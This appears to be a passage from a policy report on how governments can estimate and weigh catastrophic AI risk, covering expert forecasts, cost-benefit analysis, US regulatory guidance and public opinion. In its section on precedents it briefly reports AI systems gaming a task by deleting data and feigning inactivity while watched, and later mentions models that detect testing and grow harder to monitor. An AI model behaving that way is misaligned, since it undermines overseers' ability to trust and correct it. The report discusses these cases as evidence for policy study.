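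Neither estimate exactly matches the hazards a regulator would face. The first covers biological and autonomous weapons as well as attacks on computer systems, so it gives no separate figure for attacks on a power grid. The second covers any group that gains wealth and power through AI, including companies, while mass surveillance is in another of the 24 categories, so a legislator could not quote 18% as the chance of an entrenched dictatorship. The study is more useful for ranking risks. Both of these risks were among the five most severe and stayed above 10% with mitigations, though small differences between neighbouring risks mean little.

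### Can precedents for each step fill the gap?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates like these. They argue that a probability can make a guess look like a measurement, and that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They support policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development.

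In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without knowing the precise odds, and that the justification Narayanan and Kapoor demand would invalidate much existing law. He would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't require an exact probability. He also argues that AI catastrophe has precedents, because extinction by AI would take several steps, each resembling something that has already happened.

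- For the development of superhuman AI, a forecaster can look at systems that already beat people at chess, Go and many standardised tests.
- For a system whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, there is one that learned to delete data because that was the quickest way to sort it, and another that pretended to be inactive while researchers were watching. Companies and human agents also often fail to serve the people they work for.
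- For the fate of a less capable species, there are the many animals that humans and invasive species have driven to extinction.

Tokson says a forecaster need only estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. The arithmetic is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But the precedents show only that the steps are possible. They give little idea of how probable the steps are, because a program that deletes data to finish a sorting task is quite different from a system that seizes and keeps control of a society.

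Multiplying uncertain probabilities also increases the relative uncertainty. If a forecaster puts the probability of each of three steps somewhere between 10% and 90%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting competition, that when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, an average of the possible answers can be misleading because a few high values pull it up. Bates's best estimate is about 1.6%, but it still depends on the judgements that went into it.

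A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe involves no single superintelligent system, so Tokson's steps would not cover it, and multiplying their probabilities would underestimate the total risk even if every probability were correct.

Breaking the problem down is still useful because it shows where people disagree. In the 2023 study, the concerned group and the sceptics gave nearly the same probability that powerful AI would be built. Dividing each group's final estimate by that probability gives a chance of catastrophe, once such AI exists, of about 23% for the concerned group and about 0.13% for the sceptics. This is rough, because a ratio of medians may not match any participant's view, but it indicates that almost all the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Research on control and on how institutions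 respond would therefore do more to settle it than another forecast of when powerful AI will be built.

Tokson is right that uncertainty does not justify inaction, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no published estimate is reliable enough to use in calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is less secure, because it also concerns the probability of an unprecedented event and has the same lack of data and theory behind it.

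### Separating weak evidence from strong reassurance

A single probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a player who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six, if the unseen sides are all blank, to four in six, if they all have stars. The player might estimate one in three from the visible sides, but that number doesn't show the range. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher figure Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and treats the gap between them as ignorance.

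An expert's view can be written as three numbers that add up to one: evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N), and ignorance. The ordinary probability is C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The first expert claims to understand the problem and considers catastrophe unlikely, while the second has hardly any evidence either way. Even the camps in the 2023 study, whose opening estimates differed by a factor of 250, could in principle agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

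Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. He concedes that experts would still be trying to quantify what nobody knows, and he sees reasons why their answers could be more or less accurate than probabilities. His main aim is to describe and communicate the risk better. Different ways of combining experts' answers can also give conflicting results. But a regulator could learn whether a low estimate reflects a lack of information or good reasons for reassurance, and only the latter would justify leaving a product alone.

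### What laboratory tests can measure

Tests produce data about real systems, and they are good at measuring capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a widely used measure from METR, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the best system to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such forecasts can be checked within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes.

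The consequences of a capability are much harder to test than the capability itself. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds a way into a simulated control system for a power station. But whether a blackout follows, and how much harm it does, depends on who gets the model, whether they want to attack, how quickly the operator notices, and how long the hospitals' generators last. Entrenchment is even harder to test. Engineers can measure how accurately a system recognises faces, but no test can establish whether soldiers would refuse an order to fire on a crowd the system had identified.

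Lohn cites military simulations in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That result is precise about the models, but it doesn't show how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that AI's exam scores don't even show whether it will replace workers, and they recommend studying how people's work changes when they use AI. Such studies are slower and more expensive, and ordinary use is much easier to observe than a rare attack.

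Even specialists interpret the same measurements differently. METR (2025) noted significant disagreement about what tests of AI's ability to do AI research imply. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from hypothetical results. The measurements may also become less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most capable models are getting harder to oversee.

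### How bad, and for how long?

Two people can give different probabilities of catastrophe because they have different events in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. In a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Participants most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

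When the threshold was the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the expert median for 2050 fell to 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. For 2100 the figures were 2% and 10%. The choice of threshold can therefore account for much of the difference between a frightening headline and a reassuring one. The comparison also suggests that experts consider a serious accident likely but expect most such accidents to fall well short of global catastrophe.

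The Delphi study is harder to interpret because its top level of harm is so broad. That level includes both a million deaths and an existential threat to humanity, as well as financial losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. An expert who feared an expensive but repairable cyberattack and one who feared extinction could both assign it the same probability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian "lock in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

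Duration receives even less attention. The Delphi scale has ten columns for different kinds of harm, including deaths, damage to infrastructure and loss of democratic norms, but none for how long the harm lasts. A power outage across several countries counts as catastrophic whether it lasts a day or a year. Experts in the 2026 survey likewise estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight that are now democracies would be authoritarian by then. This is a useful estimate of democratic decline, but it counts a country that turns authoritarian in 2039 and holds free elections in 2045 the same as one whose regime can never be removed.

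Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This sets a clear standard for permanence, but the focus on collapse fits entrenchment poorly, because a regime that its people had no way to replace could still keep its economy running.

They also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The two groups gave similar estimates, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. Because the question both extended the period and widened the range of harms, it is unclear how much each change contributed to the agreement. Still, the two groups may disagree less about whether AI will eventually do severe damage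 than about when.

A regulator needs separate estimates of likelihood and severity. An expert who thinks a grid attack is likely but repairable has reason to recommend spare transformers and trained repair crews. One who thinks an attack is unlikely but could set off a permanent collapse has more reason to recommend restricting the AI systems that make such an attack possible. Both might answer "10%" to a survey about catastrophe. To distinguish their views, the regulator could ask each expert how many people would be affected and how long recovery would take.

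## How can costs and benefits be weighed when the odds are unknown?

US agencies usually multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. A 1993 executive order still requires them to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. This method works far better for road accidents than for human extinction, because the odds of extinction are unknown.

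### The break-even sum

Most of the benefit of a safety rule usually comes from the deaths it prevents, which economists convert into money using the value of a statistical life. They infer this value from what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept to slightly increase it. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation gives $14.2 million as its current official value in *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes.

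Suppose a new brake standard costs $100 million a year and prevents ten deaths. Its benefits are worth $142 million, so the agency can justify it. The standard would break even if it prevented about seven deaths a year, and the agency can use crash records to check whether seven is realistic.

Suppose an AI rule costs $1 billion a year and its only benefit is a lower chance of human extinction. The United States has about 340 million residents. Valued at $14.2 million each, their lives are worth about $4.8 quadrillion. Dividing the cost by that sum shows that the rule breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of extinction by about 2.1 in 10 million. Each resident would in effect pay $2.94 a year for that reduction.

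Few people would object to paying $2.94, but nobody can tell whether the rule would reduce the risk enough to justify it. If the annual risk were one in 1,000, the break-even cut would lower it from 1,000 in a million to about 999.8 in a million. No data could distinguish that from a cut a hundred times smaller, worth $10 million, or a hundred times larger, worth $100 billion. Two competent analysts could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the rule's benefits exceed its cost.

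The calculation is more useful for a disaster that people could repair. If an attack on the power grid would kill 10,000 people and do $100 billion of damage, the total loss would be $242 billion. A $1 billion rule would then break even if it cut the annual probability of an attack by about 0.4 percentage points, some 20,000 times the threshold for extinction. Analysts would still argue about whether the rule reduced the risk by that much, but they could study past intrusions and blackouts.

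Permanent dictatorship is also hard to value, because a regime could entrench itself without killing many people, and the value of a statistical life doesn't account for the loss of self-government. An agency could instead calculate how much avoiding that outcome would have to be worth to justify a rule's cost. A $1 billion rule that cut the annual probability of permanent dictatorship by 1 in 100,000 would break even if avoiding it were worth $100 trillion, or about $294,000 per resident. Legislators could sensibly debate whether it is worth that much, but the reduction in probability would still be a guess.

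### Posner's price for extinction

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to make such calculations practical in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). His method, "inverse cost-benefit analysis", is explained in *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book. It divides what society spends on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability that would justify the spending. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, society should spend more.

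Posner estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He doubled six billion deaths to account for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000. He estimated annual spending on the asteroid threat at about $4 million, which implied a probability of roughly 1 in 100 million a year for an impact that killed everyone. That was close to scientists' estimates, so the spending looked about right.

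The $50,000 per life was between a hundredth and a fortieth of the usual value. Posner applied this reduction to risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small dangers. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive, and the reduction has the odd effect of making extinction less costly than a disaster most people would survive. A smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people has a probability of about 1 in 250,000 a year, so Posner valued those lives at $2 million each. The total was $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction.

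Posner also considered a particle collider that a few scientists feared could turn the Earth into a small, hyperdense sphere. He assumed a 1-in-10-million annual chance of this, which gave an expected loss of $500 million over the machine's life and made the project a net loss of $100 million. Parson shows how easily the answer changes. With European physicists' upper bound of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is worth building. But a conventional value of life would multiply that loss by 40 to 100, and at the upper end of that range the collider would again not be worth building.

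Posner's method also ignores whether spending works, because it compares total spending with total loss. The right budget is zero if no available measure can reduce the risk, however terrible the outcome, and may be small if a cheap measure would remove it. Parson tolerates this flaw in a rough rule of thumb, but a regulator choosing between AI rules needs to know what each would achieve.

### The dismal theorem

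An expected loss is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose each possible loss is ten times larger than the last and a hundred times less likely. Successive losses then add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total approaches about 1.1. If each tenfold larger loss is instead half as likely as the last, they add 1, 5, 25 and so on, and the total grows without limit. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve, but not every fat tail makes the expected loss infinite.

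*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives share prices as an everyday example. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly fall in the main US index was 26.4%, but a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a worst fall of about 15%.

In his 2009 dismal theorem, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about climate change could make the expected loss infinite.

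1. An extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In a standard economic model its value is proportional to C<sup>−η</sup>, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much.
2. To decide how much people should give up now to secure one more unit of consumption later, economists average C<sup>−η</sup> over all possible futures.
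3. Consumption can be written as e<sup>y</sup>, so that a collapse means a large negative y. As the collapse deepens, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. If y follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of a deep collapse shrinks faster still, and the average is finite.
4. Nobody knows the width, because extreme events leave few data. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data produces a fatter tail, in which probability shrinks only as a power of y. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite.

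Taken literally, the theorem means that society should give up almost all its income to reduce the danger. In Phillips-Robins's climate example, scientists estimate a 5% chance of more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Warming much above six degrees is unlikely if the probabilities follow a bell curve, but if the distribution has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees exceeds 1%. Nobody knows which distribution is right. AI forecasters do not even have an agreed central estimate.

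The draft workshop paper *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) recounts the economist William Nordhaus's reply. Nordhaus argued that Weitzman's catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage, and scientists and governments who stayed improbably complacent despite danger signs. He also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about infinitely bad outcomes. His point about complacency is less reassuring for AI, because warming can be tracked through decades of temperature readings, while a model that recognises when it is being tested might show few danger signs, and a regime close to entrenching itself would have every reason to suppress them.

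Treating catastrophe as an infinite loss would also be useless for making decisions. Rendall points out that cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war. If catastrophe were an infinite loss, cutting emissions and not cutting them would look equally bad. The loss therefore needs a limit, and extinction is the obvious one. But Phillips-Robins notes that the result then depends heavily on the dollar value the analyst assigns to extinction. Replacing Posner's $600 trillion with $4.8 quadrillion multiplies the expected loss from extinction by eight.

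Weitzman also made a more modest argument that survives these objections. Suppose two equally credible advisers disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance. The owner should lean towards buying it, because being wrongly uninsured costs far more than being wrongly insured. In Rendall's numerical version, $500,000 of cover costs $200 a year. The owner gives 60% credence to an adviser who puts the chance of fire at 1 in 10,000 and 40% to one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The insurance is then worth about $230, so the owner should buy it. The higher estimate accounts for $200 of that, even though the owner trusts it less.

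Anyone can raise the expected loss by predicting something worse, which gives alarmists an advantage. Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers should have less confidence in more extravagant claims, sometimes so much less that the expected value falls as the claimed benefit rises. Rendall would reserve this kind of precaution for a few apocalyptic threats, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war. Researchers have good theoretical and empirical reasons to think that one course of action on climate change is more dangerous than the other. Experts still dispute how AI would cause such harm, so supporters of a rule would have to show that it was safer than doing nothing.

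### What a distant catastrophe is worth today

Agencies also discount future losses, counting a dollar lost later as less than a dollar lost now. One reason is that money invested today can grow, and another is that people in the future will probably be richer. At an annual discount rate r, a loss L t years from now has a present value of L/(1 + r)<sup>t</sup>. The choice of rate makes a large difference over long periods, as the present value of a $1 trillion loss shows.

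| When the loss occurs | At 2% a year | At 3% a year | At 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 50 years | $372 billion | $228 billion | $34 billion |
| In 100 years | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1.2 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, an agency could justify spending at most $1.2 billion now to prevent a certain loss of $1 trillion a century from now. At 2%, it could justify spending more than a hundred times as much.

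Discounting also gives almost no weight to whether a loss is permanent. At 7%, an annual loss that lasts a century has 99.9% of the present value of one that lasts forever. An agency using that rate would treat a dictatorship that falls after 100 years and one that never falls as nearly equal, although this difference separates a catastrophic risk from an existential one. Even at 2%, the first century accounts for 86% of the present value of a permanent loss.

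Rendall accepts discounting costs that would still leave future people better off than people today, but argues that losses that would leave them worse off deserve at least full weight. This fits the reasoning behind discounting, which assumes that future people will be richer. That assumption fails in the futures that a catastrophe rule is meant to prevent.

### Planning for the worst case

Some writers would drop expected values when nobody can state the odds. The best-known alternative is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson favours this rule for AI. It is a strict form of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against grave threats even without knowing how probable they are.

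The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a bad general rule for regulators, but in *Maximin* (2020) he describes four situations in which it may be attractive. In the first, the worst case is very bad and fairly likely. In the second, it is unlikely but so bad that its expected cost is still high. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend the same policy in both. Maximin adds more in the other two situations, when the distribution has a fat tail or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein sees a difficulty if removing the danger would be extremely expensive or would mean giving up very large gains.

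Phillips-Robins opposes maximin more firmly, and uses a hypothetical new heart drug to show why. Trials show the drug is safe and would probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001% chance that they missed a serious long-term danger. Because millions might take the drug, maximin would require the regulator to reject it. The rule can also fail to favor any option. For example, no policy eliminates the chance of a terrible pandemic, so every policy has the same worst case.

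Precaution can create catastrophic risks too. Suppose the $1 billion AI rule also delayed medical advances that would have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Those deaths would add $142 billion to its annual cost, and the break-even cut in extinction risk would rise from 2.1 in 10 million to about 3 in 100,000. A rule might also slow careful developers and let a less careful foreign rival take the lead. It could then increase the risk of extinction, and placing a higher value on each life would not justify it. Supporters can reply that developers might use the extra time to make their systems safer, and that a rule could exempt medical tools with little dangerous capability. Whether these replies hold depends on the rule's details, which maximin does not take into account.

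Phillips-Robins also rejects the premise that probabilities can be missing. A pedestrian at a crossing has to walk or wait, and either choice reflects a view of the danger. A policymaker who does nothing is likewise assuming that action would cost more than it saved. This argument shows that nobody can avoid choosing, but a choice reveals only whether someone thinks the benefit is large enough to justify acting. A regulator who adopts the $1 billion rule need only believe that it cuts the annual risk by at least 2.1 in 10 million. The regulator would make the same decision whether they thought the reduction was barely that large or a thousand times larger.

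### What US guidance asks of agencies

Federal agencies weigh costs and benefits using Circular A-4, a manual from the White House budget office. The Biden administration's November 2023 rewrite set a default discount rate of 2% and recommended a global view of costs and benefits, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Counting all eight billion people instead of only Americans, at the American value of life, would have made the break-even cut in extinction risk about 24 times smaller.

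That version lasted little more than a year. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, directed the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the circular of September 2003. The 2003 circular uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, and agencies may also test a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

The 2003 circular has no special method for extinction. It says agencies should formally analyze uncertainty, using probabilities, for rules whose annual effects reach $1 billion. If the science is too uncertain for that, an agency may describe separate scenarios without estimating their probabilities. If it cannot quantify important benefits, it should calculate how large they would have to be for the rule to break even, as in the sums above. It should also consider postponing the decision until it has more data, taking the cost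 of delay into account.

Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, vague on unknown odds, but says that decision theorists have no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes either. With a break-even analysis, an agency must at least state how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a rule's costs, though the circular doesn't explain how to judge whether it is that likely.

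In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment to Circular A-4 that would tell agencies to quantify catastrophic and existential risks as far as possible and to support the numbers with a detailed written argument. The amendment was meant to stop agencies from ignoring these risks, while not demanding impossibly precise proof from those that tried to reduce them. Separate principles would encourage each agency to keep a register of relevant risks and not to dismiss one merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require an annual plan with expert estimates and proposals for action. The written argument is the most useful part for AI because officials would have to explain how a rule reduces the danger, which a calculation alone can hide.

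Current policy has moved the other way. The 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one, with exceptions that include national security. In *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, converts the resulting costs and savings into 2024 values at 7% a year. Avoided catastrophes do not count as savings under this method, so a non-exempt AI rule would need offsetting repeals even if a break-even analysis strongly supported it. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that agencies are already overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

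### Counting only people alive today

Arguments for reducing existential risk often rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman argue that, even without this premise, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more than governments do on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They also argue that the premise would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which democratic voters would not accept.

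Suppose the US government spends $100 billion over ten years to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Ignoring discounting, the programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction during the decade by about 2 in 100,000. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply a risk per decade of about 0.4% for the AI experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. To break even, the programme would have to remove roughly 0.5% of the risk on the experts' figure and 4% on the superforecasters'. Someone who thinks it would remove 10% of the risk should therefore support it on either forecast.

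The argument fails if the risk is low enough or the programme doesn't work. At a risk of one in a million per decade, even eliminating the danger would be worth only $4.8 billion. Thornley and Shulman's case is therefore strong only if one accepts either group's forecast and thinks that government can reduce the risk by a few per cent.

A government can avoid part of this dispute by first counting the benefits of preventing disasters that society could recover from. If a rule cost $1 billion a year and prevented one $242 billion attack on the grid every 200 years, its benefits would average about $1.2 billion a year, and it would pay for itself without any estimate of the chance of extinction.

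## Why do voters and governments act more readily on harm they have seen?

An AI rule whose expected benefits exceed its costs can still fail to pass, because voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster. Most research on this problem concerns floods, storms and charity appeals. How far it applies to AI is uncertain, since by 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they already worried about the technology.

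### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the tragedy of the commons, each fishing crew gains by catching more, and together the crews deplete the fish. Societies can escape this trap by learning from experience, as when crews see their catches shrink and agree on quotas. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different trap, in which catastrophes are so rare that a society gets no such lessons. Wiener attributes their neglect mainly to unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

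People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to treat a danger as remote when they have no example to recall (unavailability). Their concern also does not keep pace with the number of victims (mass numbing). Ministers and executives usually take care partly because voters and courts can punish them afterwards, but nobody could punish them after human extinction (underdeterrence). Deterrence would be similarly weak if a regime entrenched itself, even though the victims would survive, because the regime would control the courts and the elections.

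Wiener concludes that the best argument for early precaution is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. A food regulator unsure about a new additive can approve it, watch for illness and withdraw it, but an irreversible catastrophe cannot be corrected afterwards. He also warns that precaution can create catastrophic risks of its own.

Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, though people often worry more than experts about dangers they have experienced.

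### Insensitivity to scale

The evidence for numbing comes from experiments that vary the number of victims and little else. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were dying, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. A hundredfold increase in deaths raised the average amount by a tenth.

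*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports that participants saw more benefit in saving 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 than in saving the same number from a camp of 250,000. Participants also said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants were in effect willing to spend about $1,111 per life in the smaller emergency and $100 in the larger one.

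These participants seem to have responded to the proportion of people saved. That habit should favour preventing extinction, which would kill everyone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of Americans in the basic version said the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The more common answer is defensible, because the first step involves four times as many deaths. But when the researchers described a long and very good future that survivors could have, most people chose the step to extinction as worse. People may therefore undervalue permanence mainly because they do not think about it unprompted.

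### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Politicians care more about how people vote than about what they say in experiments. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending with votes for the president's party across US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as compensation for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences.

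Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on votes, although they estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all.

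Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 return is an average, and Healy and Malhotra caution that the next project might achieve less than those the government had already chosen. Even so, the return would have to be far lower to justify spending so much more on relief than on preparedness.

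Healy and Malhotra found little support for the obvious explanation, that voters are short-sighted. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The form of relief mattered more than its timing. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Everyone can see debris in the street, so visible harm alone did not make voters grateful for a public remedy.

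The study measured spending, so it may apply less to AI regulation, where many rules cost the treasury little. To the extent that it does apply, it is discouraging, because safety rules don't pay anyone. The deepfake law paid its beneficiaries nothing, but it passed after a teenager and her mother campaigned for it. Nobody would survive extinction to testify about it, although people harmed in smaller AI accidents could testify about those.

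### Elections, industry and rival states

Even if voters are patient, politicians have reasons to wait. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, and presidents every four. At least half of the $15 benefit from preparedness comes after the first four-year cycle, when another president may get the credit. An AI rule that prevents a catastrophe in 2045 would help almost no one now in office win an election.

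The costs of such a rule come early and fall on a few companies. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. If five developers split the cost of a $1 billion rule, each would pay $200 million and so have a strong reason to hire lobbyists. A benefit of the same size spread over the US population is worth about $3 a person, which is too little to make many people write to Congress.

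Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome. They point to new US political fundraising groups that aim to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. But industry does not always oppose regulation, since a large developer may welcome a rule if it can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot.

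Competition between states adds a tragedy of the commons to Wiener's uncommons. A country that slows its AI companies takes all the economic and military losses but shares the reduction in risk with every other country, and that reduction may be small if a rival continues. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same problem among companies, where no company believes it can stop alone because the least cautious developer would take the lead. Countries that overfish can see the stock decline and return to negotiations, but governments in an AI race might get no comparable signal before an irreversible loss.

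### Public concern in 2026

Surveys show widespread concern about catastrophic risk from AI, which suggests that the risk does not simply fail to come to mind. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

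Poll answers depend on wording, and "could potentially" sets a low bar, so someone who sees a very small chance of extinction could honestly say they were somewhat concerned. But *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told another pollster, AP-NORC, that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

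These figures are only weak evidence against Wiener's expectation that the public would worry less than experts. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, while researchers usually ask experts for probabilities, and the answers are hard to compare. Several other obstacles to regulation may remain even when public concern is high.

The best-supported explanation is that voters give AI lower priority than other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that US voters' top concerns in October 2026 were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. A voter can fear AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices,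 in which case candidates don't have to respond to that fear.

The kind of danger people imagine also affects what they demand. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children were the most effective at mobilising them. Warnings about existential risk were the least effective in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. Because the researchers want to mobilise the public and were looking for messages that would do so, an independent replication would be useful. Their results also predate the warnings of September 2026.

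In 1983, *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, did raise public concern about an existential threat. Trippenbach and colleagues say that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people can respond to the threat of a catastrophe on a scale they have never seen, provided they have seen something like its beginning. Blackouts and hacked hospitals are precedents of this kind for attacks on infrastructure. Surveillance under existing dictatorships is a precedent for entrenchment, though mostly for people who have lived under them.

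Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust is a reason to want independent standards, but also a reason to doubt warnings from inside those companies. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. The public may therefore support rules against misuse more readily than rules to prevent loss of control over AI systems.

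The remaining difficulty is that Americans agree more on restraining AI development than on how far to restrain it. Thirty per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported more support for slowing development than for halting it.

Party differences may also be growing. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In YouGov's September survey, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The pollsters asked different questions, so the wider gap does not prove the parties moved apart. But it does mean that Democratic legislators heard more demand for action on severe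 risks than Republican legislators did.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

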